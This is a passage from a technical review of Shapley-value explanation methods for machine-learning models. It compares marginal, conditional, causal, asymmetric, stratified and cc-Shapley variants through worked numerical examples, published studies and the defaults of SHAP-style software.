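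Defenders of the conditional version sometimes encourage this reading. Aas and colleagues describe explaining a single prediction as trying to identify how features "influenced" the output. Gnasso denies that the method answers a causal query but calls its result "a valid statement of model-internal feature use". That description is hard to reconcile with the simulation in which X2 has an importance of 1.28 even though the model does not use it. Both papers would be more accurate if they described the result as information about the output.

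### Whether explanations have to be causal

Rozenfeld, who regards explanation as causal, would probably not accept a defence based on prediction. Rozenfeld cites Pearl's remark that data are "profoundly dumb" because they contain correlations but not causes, and argues that if an analyst provides no causal structure, implicit assumptions will take its place.

That argument is right about questions whose answers depend on the causal graph. Anyone who gives a single number for the real-world effect of setting X1 without knowing the graph has in effect assumed something about it. But the best guess after observing that X1 is 1 is the same under every graph, so someone can make it without knowing the causal structure and without implicitly assuming one.

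Covert and colleagues accept part of Rozenfeld's premise. In *Explaining by Removing*, they call explaining a prediction "fundamentally a causality question" about what makes the model behave as it does. They distinguish this from the question of whether a feature causes the real outcome, which is hard to answer from observational data. They recommend conditioning for studying statistical relationships, including hidden influences on a model, but say other ways of removing features may be better for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

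Covert and colleagues also look for support in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently, they tend to replace a surprising detail with a more normal one. Conditioning resembles this because it gives more weight to plausible alternatives. This is a fairly weak argument for conditioning in particular, because the method of Taufiq and colleagues, which intervenes on features but stays within a realistic region, also excludes implausible alternatives. Covert and colleagues say that their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive.

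A more direct answer to Rozenfeld is that people need different value functions to answer different questions. *Shapley Explanations*, an online review of these methods, classifies questions by whether they concern the model or the world, and whether they concern associations, interventions or what would have happened otherwise. It assigns the marginal version to questions about the model. It assigns the conditional version to questions about associations in the world, because conditioning can't distinguish a causal effect from confounding. Neither version is generally suitable for questions about interventions in the world.

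This classification resolves much of the disagreement, but conditional values describe the model as well as the world. Models A and B have the same features with the same joint distribution, yet their conditional values differ because the models differ. The values describe associations between the features and a particular model's output, so they change if either the population or the model changes.

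Rozenfeld's objection is strongest when someone presents conditional values as an account of how the model works. A bank's model receives all of an applicant's features at once, so it doesn't need to guess. The guesses are made by an imaginary observer who learns the features one at a time. Marginal values also rely on imaginary cases, but an engineer could run the model on each of them and see the output. The best-guess derivation shows that conditional values correctly describe what the observer learns from each feature, but the observer can learn a great deal from a feature the model doesn't use.

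## What credit for an unused feature says about a model

Model A ignores X1, but the conditional version still credits X1 with 4 of the 15 points in the model's prediction. Critics say this misdescribes the model. On the best-guess reading, the credit is correct because knowing X1 helps someone guess the output. The disagreement matters in practice because a loan applicant or auditor who sees a feature in an explanation will probably conclude that the model uses it.

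### Two identical features

Janzing and colleagues make the criticism with a very simple model. Two binary features, X1 and X2, always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns X1 and ignores X2. When both features are 1, the calculation is:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v, only X1 known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only X2 known | 1 | 1/2 |
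| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to X1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credit to X2 | 1/4 | 0 |

When both features are 0, the conditional version gives each −1/4. The unused feature therefore gets half the credit in every case.

As with model A, giving X2 credit doesn't violate any of Shapley's axioms, including the one about players who add nothing. The axioms apply to v, and learning X2 raises v from 1/2 to 1 when X1 is unknown.

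Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state a similar requirement for the model itself, which they call the dummy property. A feature i is a dummy if changing it never changes the output while the other features stay fixed:

f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x_i′, x_rest) for all values x_i, x_i′ and x_rest

The property requires every dummy feature to get a share of zero. The conditional version fails it, as the example shows. The marginal version always satisfies it, because adding a dummy feature to a coalition only fixes an input that the model ignores, so the average output doesn't change.

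Sundararajan and Najmi call the dummy property, which gives an unused feature no credit, a natural requirement. It is natural if an explanation should list what the model uses. But someone who wants to know which features help to predict the output has no reason to accept it, so the property can't settle which kind of explanation to prefer.

The property requires an unused feature to get a share of zero, but a share of zero doesn't prove that a feature is unused. In model B, which uses both features, the marginal share of X1 is zero for anyone whose X1 is exactly average. An auditor can test directly whether a model uses a feature by changing that input for many cases and checking whether any output changes.

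Conditional credit for an unused feature comes only from coalitions that leave out at least one feature the model does use, because the prediction is certain once all the used features are known. The credit can also have the opposite sign to the rest of the explanation. For a person with X1 = −1 and X2 = 1.5, model A still predicts 15, but the conditional shares are −4 for X1 and 19 for X2. This person might think that a low X1 had lowered their prediction by 4 points, although no value of X1 would have changed it.

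Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example, in which the model returns the square of one feature, y, and ignores another, x. In one very rare case both features are 5. Otherwise x is 1, and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The model predicts 25 for the rare case, and its average prediction is about 2.5. Either feature is enough to identify the rare case, so the conditional version divides the difference equally between them, and the unused x gets about 11 points.

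They also tested the method on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They trained the model with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Of the ten features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave credit to the other seven.

Correlation may not be the only reason an unused feature gets credit. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages from patients who matched the case being explained. If no other patient has exactly the same value of a feature, the only match is the case itself, and that feature seems to determine the prediction. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, every value became unique and all ten features got identical shares. A column of random numbers would have got as much credit as body mass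 index, because its values would also have been unique.

They tried to reduce the problem by counting patients as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the shares then depended on which limit they used. With an accurate estimate of the conditional distribution, an unused feature that is independent of all the others would get no credit. Before interpreting credit for an unused feature, an analyst therefore needs to check that the credit doesn't come from the estimation method.

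### Tests with health, loan and gene data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and compare the two on three real datasets.

On one dataset, a US health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but they included it among the features to be explained. Marginal Shapley values gave BMI no credit, while conditional Shapley values gave it some and gave the other features less than when BMI was left out of the explanation.

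This demonstration does not test which explanation is better, because it has no measure of that. It confirms that BMI carries information about the model's output, presumably in part because people with a high BMI tend to have a large waist.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values and, separately, by conditional ones. They then replaced up to ten feature values with the features' averages, one at a time from the top of each ranking. They measured each ranking's success by how far the predicted log odds of default fell, log odds being the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall than the conditional one.

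This result was guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal share is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average. Changing the features with the largest marginal shares first therefore lowers the output at least as fast as any other order.

Model B shows how the conditional ranking can do worse. For x = (1.5, 1), the marginal shares are 7.5 for X1 and 10 for X2, while the conditional shares are 11.5 and 6. Someone who follows the conditional ranking changes X1 first and lowers the output by 7.5, although changing X2 would have lowered it by 10.

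The loan experiment shows that this difference can be large with real data. It supports using marginal values to find which entries on a form matter most to the score. It is weaker evidence about what applicants should do, because it changes each feature without changing the others. An applicant who actually earned more might also ask for a smaller loan, and applicants can't change their age to the average.

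The third comparison used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus random noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response, then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using conditional values and once using marginal values. Down to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking.

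Lasso often keeps only one gene from a correlated group, and it may drop the causal one. Marginal Shapley values give the dropped gene no credit, while conditional Shapley values give it some if it is correlated with a gene that the model kept.

Conditional values give a correlated gene the same credit whether or not it is a cause. Suppose model A predicts a drug response using gene X2 but not the correlated gene X1, which still gets 4 points. That credit reveals a cause the model missed if X1 is the real cause, but it is misleading if X2 is. In these data, spreading the credit recovered more causes than it displaced. This makes the ranking useful for choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, as Chen and colleagues propose.

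The advantage also depended on the model. Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty that encourages correlated features to share the weight. Marginal values found more of the causal genes with this model than with Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values with Lasso. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

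An Elastic Net model uses more of the correlated genes, so their credit reflects how the model makes its predictions. A Lasso model uses few of them, and the conditional Shapley values then give credit to the rest. This difference may not matter to a researcher who wants a list of promising genes, but it would matter to someone checking the model.

### Can an explanation be true to both?

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) argue in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, against Chen and colleagues' description, that conditional values are true to the model as well as the data. This is right in the sense that conditional values change when the model's predictions change, although models that agree on every case that can occur get the same conditional values.

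Michiels and colleagues illustrate the need for both kinds of explanation with one model in two settings. The model takes two correlated binary features, X1 and X2, and returns X1. In a court, X1 is whether a convict has reoffended before, X2 is race, and the model predicts future offences. In a hospital, X1 is a high heart rate, X2 is obesity, and the model predicts a heart attack.

They say the court needs an explanation that gives X1 all the credit, because the model doesn't use race. The patient should see some credit for obesity, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so reduce the predicted risk.

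The hospital argument depends on the causal assumption that obesity affects heart rate. If a lack of exercise caused both instead, obesity would get the same conditional credit, but losing weight without exercising more would leave the prediction unchanged. The conditional values would then give the patient the wrong advice. Rozenfeld's charge therefore applies to this defence of conditional values, but not to the calculation. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that causal relations are easier to interpret, but say that analysts often don't know them.

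Their own proposal is to show two parts of each conditional share. The arithmetic is the same as for the direct and indirect effects of Heskes and colleagues, but with conditioning in place of interventions. The dependence part is the change that comes from updating the distribution of the unknown features, and the direct part is the rest. For the case x = (1, 1.5), it gives:

| | Direct part | Dependence part | Conditional share |
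|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, X1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Model A, X2 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Model B, X1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B, X2 | 11 | 3 | 14 |

The direct part of an unused feature is always zero, so a chart that showed both parts would make it much harder to mistake X1 for a feature model A uses. But the direct parts aren't marginal Shapley values. In model A, X2 has a direct part of 11 and a marginal share of 15, because in half of the orderings X1 raises the expected output before X2 becomes known. Michiels and colleagues point out that the direct parts also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

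### Proxies for protected traits

The court example raises a problem that leaving race out of a model doesn't solve, because the model can still produce different results for different groups by using a proxy, a feature that carries information about race. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders avoided certain neighbourhoods, often those where ethnic minorities lived. They write that researchers disagree about whether explanations should include this indirect influence. Some value what it reveals about proxies, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't change the output.

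A small example shows what the conditional version adds. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 100 points from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district, and uses nothing else. There are two ethnic groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% of people live in the district, compared with 20% in the second. The average effect on the score is −50. For someone from the first group who lives in the district, the shares are:

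| | Credit to ethnic group | Credit to district |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −50 |
| Conditional | −15 | −35 |

The −15 comes from the ordering in which the person's ethnic group is known first. The average effect in that group is −80, 30 points below the overall average. In the other ordering, the district is already known and learning the group changes nothing. Averaging −30 and 0 over the two orderings gives −15.

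The conditional share therefore reveals a real disparity in the model's scores that the marginal share of zero doesn't show. But an auditor could find the disparity more easily by comparing the two groups' average scores. The averages are −80 and −20, a gap of 60 points, four times the size of the Shapley share. Chen and colleagues, who suggest using conditional values to detect bias, also note that a simple analysis of correlations can identify proxies.

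The share also doesn't show that the model uses ethnic group. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this mistake. An organisation may require its model to ignore a trait, and even if the model does ignore it, a conditional explanation could convince an auditor that the model uses it. If the two groups in the example lived in entirely separate districts, each feature would get −25, whether the model used the district or the ethnic group.

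Credit for a trait also does not show that the disparity is unjustified. In Datta and colleagues' hypothetical moving company, the conditional version would credit gender even if the model selected people only for their ability to lift heavy weights. Whether such a rule is fair depends on the job and the law. An explanation can help identify the rule, but the marginal share of lifting ability does this more directly than the conditional share of gender.

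A marginal share of zero isn't enough to clear a model either. It doesn't show whether the model uses proxies, and someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit the marginal version's reliance on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones used to calculate the explanations, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor concerned about both direct use and proxies would do better to test for them separately. Changing the trait on real cases tests for direct use if the trait is an input, and comparing the scores of different groups is a way to look for proxies.

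### Adding a copy of a feature

Since the conditional version can credit features outside the model, someone has to decide which features to include in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues show that this decision can change the shares of all the others. Suppose an explanation covers features A and B, and an analyst adds C, an exact copy of B. The copy contains no new information, so every coalition that includes B, C or both has the same value. The share of A nevertheless changes:

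Without the copy: φA = 1/2 × (what A adds first) + 1/2 × (what A adds after B)

With the copy: φA = 1/3 × (what A adds first) + 2/3 × (what A adds after B)

With two features, A comes before B in half of the orderings. Adding C, a copy of B, means A comes before both in only a third of the orderings, so the information in B is more likely to be known already when A is added.

In model A, copying the unused X1 reduces the credit of X2, the only feature that the model uses:

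| Number of X1 columns | Credit to X2 | Credit to each X1 column | Total for X1 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 9.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 7.73 | 0.73 | 7.27 |

As copies are added, X2's share falls towards 7 and the total for the X1 columns rises towards 8. With enough copies, information the model doesn't use gets more than half of the credit, although neither the model nor the population has changed.

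Exact copies are rare, but datasets often contain several measures of nearly the same thing, such as waist circumference and BMI. Chen and colleagues found this effect in real data, where adding BMI to the explanation of a mortality model reduced the importance of the other features. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive trait and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it exactly, B's credit would depend on whether the audit included C.

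The marginal version handles copies better in a linear model. A copy that the model ignores gets no credit and leaves the other shares unchanged. If training splits a weight of 10 equally between two copies of X2, each gets 7.5 points in this case, for the same total of 15. The split can be arbitrary, but it describes the trained model.

Treating B and C as a single player removes the problem for exact copies. It is less clear how to treat features with a correlation of 0.9, which overlap but are not identical. Kumar and colleagues also discuss asymmetric Shapley values, which would give C nothing if the analyst knew that it was an effect of B. They consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

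The copying problem shows that conditional values depend on which features are included in the calculation, not that they assume causation. That choice of features has nothing to do with the model or the population. A statement such as "BMI contributed 3 points" is therefore incomplete unless it says which other features were included.

### What the common software calculates

Most people who see a Shapley explanation won't face these problems in full, because most software calculates marginal values. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) review the main packages and find that almost all produce only marginal values. The most popular, the Python package SHAP, offers several methods that treat unknown features differently.

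SHAP's KernelExplainer works with any model. According to the SHAP documentation, it replaces missing features with their values from a background dataset, which gives marginal Shapley values. For linear models, the user chooses a "masker", the component that fills in the missing features. According to the documentation, the Independent and Partition maskers give marginal values and the Impute masker gives conditional ones. The documentation warns that, with Impute, a feature can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model depends on.

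For models made of decision trees, SHAP by default calculates marginal values if the user supplies background data and uses a method called path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list this automatic choice as new in version 0.47 (March 2025) and list no later change to it up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The changes SHAP lists for the version 0.53.0 release candidate don't alter it either. Another Python package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user asks for the marginal one.

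The SHAP documentation says that its marginal option for trees handles dependence "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. Users could easily read too much into this wording, because Janzing and colleagues' argument is about changes to a program's inputs, not changes in the world.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to approximate conditional values without estimating how the features depend on one another. In each tree, it takes the branch that matches the case's value when a split uses a known feature, and follows both branches when the feature is unknown, weighting them by the number of training rows that went each way.

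Path-dependent TreeSHAP can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees. No branch depends on such a feature, so adding it to a coalition never changes v. Kumar and colleagues explain that the trees contain no information about how features outside the model are distributed. If Chen and colleagues had used a tree model for their mortality data and left out BMI, path-dependent TreeSHAP would have given BMI zero credit, however closely it was correlated with waist circumference.

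But a feature can appear in a tree without affecting its predictions, and then it may get credit. Suppose a tree first splits on whether X1 is positive. Each branch then splits on whether X2 is positive, and the tree returns 10 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The split on X1 makes no difference to the output. If X1 is positive in half of the training rows, and X2 is positive in 80% of those rows and 20% of the others, the shares for a case with both features positive are:

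| Structure of the tree | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on X1, then on X2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Splits on X2, then on X1 | 0 | 5 |
| Splits only on X2 | 0 | 5 |

All three trees make the same predictions. If only the signs of the features are recorded, the true conditional shares are 1.5 and 3.5 for each tree, and the marginal shares are 0 and 5. The path-dependent method matches either the conditional or the marginal shares, depending on the order of the splits. This is an example of the bias that Jullum and colleagues describe as often severe. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, told them the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

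Analysts who want conditional values can use shapr, a package for R and Python. Its user guide, *general usage*, lists eight ways of sampling the unknown features. One of these, "independence", ignores the known values and so gives marginal Shapley values. The package's current description, *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values*, says that accounting for dependence gives more accurate estimates of the "true" Shapley values. Users of SHAP and shapr can therefore get different explanations for the same prediction, both presented as Shapley values. If a chart doesn't name the version, readers can't tell whether it could include an unused feature.

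### How analysts judged the versions

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is the most direct evidence of how these differences affect people who use explanations at work. Conditional explanations raised participants' confidence without making them more accurate. The participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, reviewed each case on the same kind of screen, which showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest shares, and short written reasons based on those shares. Some cases had no explanation, and the participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

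The participants also rated each explanation as clear or confusing. The odds of a "clear" rating were 52% higher than the average across versions for the version that draws each unknown feature separately. They were 23% higher for the conditional version and 18% higher for the marginal one, but either of these differences could be due to chance. The ratings give little support to Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' suggestion that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to understand, since the marginal version is also true to the model in this sense and scored slightly lower than the conditional one.

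The increase in confidence also can't yet be attributed to credit for correlated features. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose nearly as much, by 49%, with a version that replaced unknown features with their averages. That version ignores correlations and never gives credit to an unused feature.

The study measured whether people judged the risk in each case correctly, not whether they understood the model. A feature the model ignores may still be good evidence of fraud, so someone could misunderstand the model and make a better decision as a result. To find out whether conditional explanations mislead people about what a model uses, researchers would need to include a feature they know the model ignores and ask participants whether changing it would change the score, a question Oliveira e Silva and colleagues didn't ask.

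## Replacing hidden assumptions with stated ones

Several critics of conditional Shapley values recommend writing down what causes what and using it in the calculation. Some methods for doing this require the analyst to know only a rough causal order, such as age before education, while others require a causal graph of every feature and the outcome.

### Putting known causes first

Asymmetric Shapley values need the least causal information from the analyst, who states only which features come before which others. The calculation then uses only the feature orderings that agree. In Frye and colleagues' census example, placing four features ahead of the other eight left 967,680 of the 479,001,600 possible orderings (1 in 495) and changed which feature looked most important.

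Frye and colleagues also tried the method on one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Each recording contains 178 measurements, and a neural network predicts whether it shows an epileptic seizure. Because time runs in one direction, they used a single ordering, from the earliest measurement to the latest. Ordinary marginal Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second, while the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 measurements.

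Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so one part of a recording is generally as informative as another. The early measurements get the credit because they come first, and the reverse ordering would presumably favour the late ones. The asymmetric values measure how much each measurement adds to the accuracy achieved with the earlier ones. Frye and colleagues checked this by training separate networks on longer and longer stretches of the recording, and the networks' accuracy closely followed the running total of the values. Someone designing a seizure detector could conclude that a seventh of a second of data is nearly enough. This conclusion about prediction doesn't require one measurement to cause the next.

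The order matters most when features work in combination. Heskes and colleagues show this with the model that returns 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they match. They let the features match with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the strength of the causal link between them. When both features are 0, the shares are:

| | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −1/4 + ε/4 | −1/4 + ε/4 |
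| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | −1/4 | −1/4 + ε/2 |
| Asymmetric, if X1 causes X2 | 0 | −1/2 + ε/2 |
| Asymmetric, if X2 causes X1 | −1/2 + ε/2 | 0 |

As ε shrinks to zero, the conditional and causal shares all approach −1/4, the right answer for independent features. The asymmetric shares still jump to 0 and −1/2, and reversing the useless arrow swaps them. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks trained on 100 examples at a time.

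An additive model such as model B, which returns 5·X1 + 10·X2, has no such jump. If its features are independent, each adds the same amount in either ordering, so a useless causal arrow doesn't change the explanation. But analysts usually want explanations for complicated models, which are likely to combine features. For those models, a mistaken belief in a very weak causal link can change the explanation completely.

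### Two days at 13 degrees

Causal Shapley values avoid the jump because they use all the feature orderings. The analyst specifies the causal order of groups of features and what causes the correlations within each group.

Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of decision trees on seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011, two numbers that together give the time of year, the temperature, how warm it felt, the wind speed and the humidity. They placed the long-term trend first, the season second and the weather last.

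They then compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. The temperature was 13 degrees Celsius on the October day and 13.27 on the December day, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Those figures are low for October and high for December. The marginal version explained the two days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The asymmetric version put most of the weight on the season. The causal version gave credit to both temperature and season, and distinguished between the days.

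Model A, which returns 10·X2, shows how this happens. Let X1 be the season and X2 the temperature, with a correlation of 0.8 because the season affects the temperature. X2 is −0.5 on both a day in October and a day in December, so the model predicts −5 for each. In October X1 is 0, so we would expect an X2 of 0. In December X1 is −1, so we would expect an X2 of −0.8.

| | October, season | October, temperature | December, season | December, temperature |
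|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Causal | 0 | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −5 | −8 | 3 |

In the asymmetric version, the December temperature raises the prediction because the day is warm for December. The causal version averages this effect with the effect from the other ordering, in which someone sets the temperature before the season and the temperature accounts for the whole −5.

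Heskes and colleagues don't claim that one of these is always better. They cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios, which would favour the causal version, and another that people blame the earliest cause in a chain, which would favour the asymmetric version. They say user studies are still needed.

The study leaves out ordinary conditional values, so it can't show how much the causal order contributed. In the small example, the conditional shares would equal the causal ones because the model uses only the temperature. The rental model uses both the season and the temperature, but conditioning would also have credited the season through its correlation with the temperature.

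The study's assumptions are also less natural than they look. Heskes and colleagues treated the weather features as interacting because they didn't know how to describe the relations between them. This implies that changing any of the features would change the others. But although how warm a day feels depends on the temperature and the wind, making people feel warmer would not raise the temperature.

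They treated the two season numbers as confounded, so setting one leaves the other at its usual distribution. But the two numbers are the coordinates of a date on a circle, and most of the resulting pairs correspond to no date. The causal version can therefore require a model to extrapolate, as the marginal version does.

### Comparing drivers of the same age

Rozenfeld's stratified method aims to avoid extrapolation while skipping the full conditional calculation. The analyst picks a feature to group by and calculates marginal Shapley values within each group. Each group has its own average prediction, and the analyst uses causal knowledge to decide which feature should be assigned the difference between that average and the overall one.

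The model with two slopes has two groups, one with negative X1 and X2 = 0, and one with positive X1 and X2 = 1. With the same numbers as before, the prediction for x1 = −2 is −2, the average in its group is −0.798 and the overall average is 1.596. X1 gets the difference between the prediction and the group average, −2 − (−0.798) = −1.202. The difference between the group average and the overall average, −0.798 − 1.596 = −2.394, goes to X2 if X2 causes X1 and to X1 if X1 causes X2. In the second case, X1 gets the whole −3.596.

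These are exactly the asymmetric Shapley values. Rozenfeld finds the match remarkable because the stratified method uses marginal averages and the asymmetric one uses conditional averages. But every row in a group has the same X2, so an average over the group is already conditional on X2. When X2 is the cause, the two methods therefore do the same calculation. When X1 is the cause, they match because X1 completely determines X2 in this model, so X2 adds nothing once X1 is known. If X1 only partly determined X2, X2 could still deserve some credit.

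The stratified method therefore conditions only on the grouping feature, whose causal role the analyst must state. The analyst can also replace the overall average with another baseline, such as the average for a different group, to ask what distinguishes a case from that group. Rozenfeld warns that an extreme baseline can distort the shares.

Rozenfeld applied the method to the French motor-insurance data, using a model that predicts the logarithm of a driver's claim rate. Rozenfeld explained the predictions for 3,150 policies, 50 for each age from 18 to 80, comparing each policy only with those of drivers of the same age. The average prediction at each age was close to the overall average for drivers over 27 but very different for younger drivers. Rozenfeld attributed this difference to age, because age affects a driver's insurance score, which can't affect age.

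The stratified version gave the score higher shares than ordinary marginal values did for older drivers, and lower shares for younger ones. The shares of features other than the score and age barely changed. The ordinary version also gave age a negative share among drivers aged 30 to 40, but the stratified version didn't. A few very young drivers with the best possible score got unusually low shares for it. Rozenfeld suggests that they may be exceptionally safe drivers, or that their records may be wrong.

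These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct shares for real policies, so the example can't show that they are more accurate. The data also suited the method, because age and the score were the only strongly correlated pair left after Rozenfeld removed population density, which nearly duplicated the area code. With five or six strongly correlated features, the analyst would have to match drivers on several of them at once, and many groups would be too small to use.

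### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a problem that remains even if nobody reads the shares as effects. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Of all patients, 15% have diabetes, whatever they eat for breakfast.

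Glucose is a collider, a variable with two or more causes in the graph. Once we know its value, evidence for one cause counts as evidence against the other. Suppose a patient's glucose is 140. This alone raises the chance of diabetes from 15% to 61%. We then learn that C was 100. After such a large breakfast, we would expect a glucose level of about 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. The patient's level is closer to 125, so the chance of diabetes falls to 2%.

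For a model that calculates this chance correctly, the shares for this patient in percentage points are:

| | Credit to breakfast | Credit to glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −39 | 26 |
| Conditional | −30 | 17 |
| Causal | −35 | 23 |
| Asymmetric (breakfast first) | 0 | −13 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 17 |

In each row above cc-Shapley, the shares add up to the fall from 15% to 2%, apart from rounding. The marginal, conditional and causal versions all give breakfast a large negative share. Martin and Haufe found the same pattern for conditional and causal Shapley values across many simulated patients, with high values of C lowering the estimated risk.

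Someone who read this as an effect would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. A reader can also go wrong without using causal language. The statement "Patients who eat more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes" is purely statistical, but it is false here because breakfast and diabetes are independent. Knowing what a patient ate helps predict diabetes only if the glucose level is already known.

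In this example, a conditional share can still be read as a measure of how much someone should revise a guess. Anyone who knew the glucose level and then learned about the breakfast should lower their estimate. But an average of such revisions can't be read as a simple association between the feature and the outcome, because it combines an ordering in which breakfast reveals nothing with one in which it reveals a great deal. To distinguish this case from one in which the feature really is less common among people with diabetes, a reader has to look at the separate coalitions or know the causal graph.

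Martin and Haufe's solution treats the feature under study differently from the other known features. For feature j and a coalition S of other features, they replace the usual contribution with

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The calculation sets the features in S and only observes X_j. If someone sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so observing breakfast gives no information about diabetes and breakfast gets zero credit. Glucose keeps its credit because it still depends on diabetes when someone sets the breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit whenever the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

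They also simulated patients for whom a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect blood sugar. Conditional values made a high body mass index look protective, and the new values corrected this. In real measurements of eight proteins, the new values for the protein PKC were closer than the conditional values to its simple association with the target protein.

After this correction, the shares no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient above, the only nonzero share is +17 for glucose, although the estimated risk is 13 points below average. Someone who wanted to know why the risk was so low would see only a share that raises it. Asymmetric values explain the low risk better. They put breakfast first and give glucose −13, because a level of 140 after such a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes.

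Martin and Haufe acknowledge that an adapted form of the asymmetric method works in this example, but they object to how it treats longer chains. The method credits a feature that affects the outcome through an intermediate variable, but not one that the outcome affects in the same indirect way, because the intermediate variable comes first and contains all the same information. A symptom that a disease causes indirectly would then seem irrelevant, even though it helps to predict the disease.

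Their own method explains the real outcome and, by design, does not depend on the details of any one model. It is therefore better suited to a scientist who wants to learn about diabetes than to an auditor who wants to know what a model does. A model that estimates diabetes risk should use breakfast as an input, and the marginal share of −39 correctly reflects this use.

### One causal model for every coalition

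Even with the right graph, causal Shapley values take a lot of work to estimate. The usual approach is to find, for each coalition, a formula that expresses the effect of an intervention in terms of ordinary data. In the salary example, the effect of setting education is the expected salary for that education at each age, averaged over employees' ages. Twenty features have more than a million coalitions, and each may need its own formula and fitted models.

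*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* replaces these with a single simulation of the whole system. The analyst provides the full causal graph, and a program learns how each variable depends on its direct causes. To estimate v(S), the program fixes the features in S, generates the remaining features in causal order and averages the model's output. If the graph and the data determine the effect, every simulation with the right graph that reproduces the data gives the same answer.

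The paper adds a shortcut for coalitions that must have equal values. In a chain where A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A makes no difference once B is set. The coalition of A and B therefore has the same value as B alone, so the program calculates that value only once. On random graphs in which each possible arrow had a 10% chance of appearing, the shortcut removed about 90% of the calculations for the larger graphs. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, an explanation took 21 minutes with the shortcut and 25 minutes when the program only stored results for repeated coalitions.

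The shortcut doesn't help if every feature in the graph is a direct input to the model, because each one then has its own arrow to the prediction. This is common when the aim is to explain a trained model. According to the paper, though, developers should often leave out inputs that add nothing once the others are known.

In a simulation with known answers, the programs that reproduced the data best also gave the most accurate Shapley values, and a program that assumed linear relationships did poorly. But the simulation used the correct graph. According to the paper, its estimates are sensitive to errors in the graph, and a close fit to the data won't reveal such errors when several graphs fit equally well.

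### What the analyst has to know

The methods ask for different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Do the shares add up to the prediction minus the average? |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Which features come before which | Yes |
| Causal, with groups | An order of groups, and the reason for the correlations within each | Yes |
| Causal, with one simulation | The full graph, including any confounders | Yes |
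| Stratified | A grouping feature and its causal role | Yes, with the overall average as baseline |
| cc-Shapley | The full graph of the features and the outcome | No |

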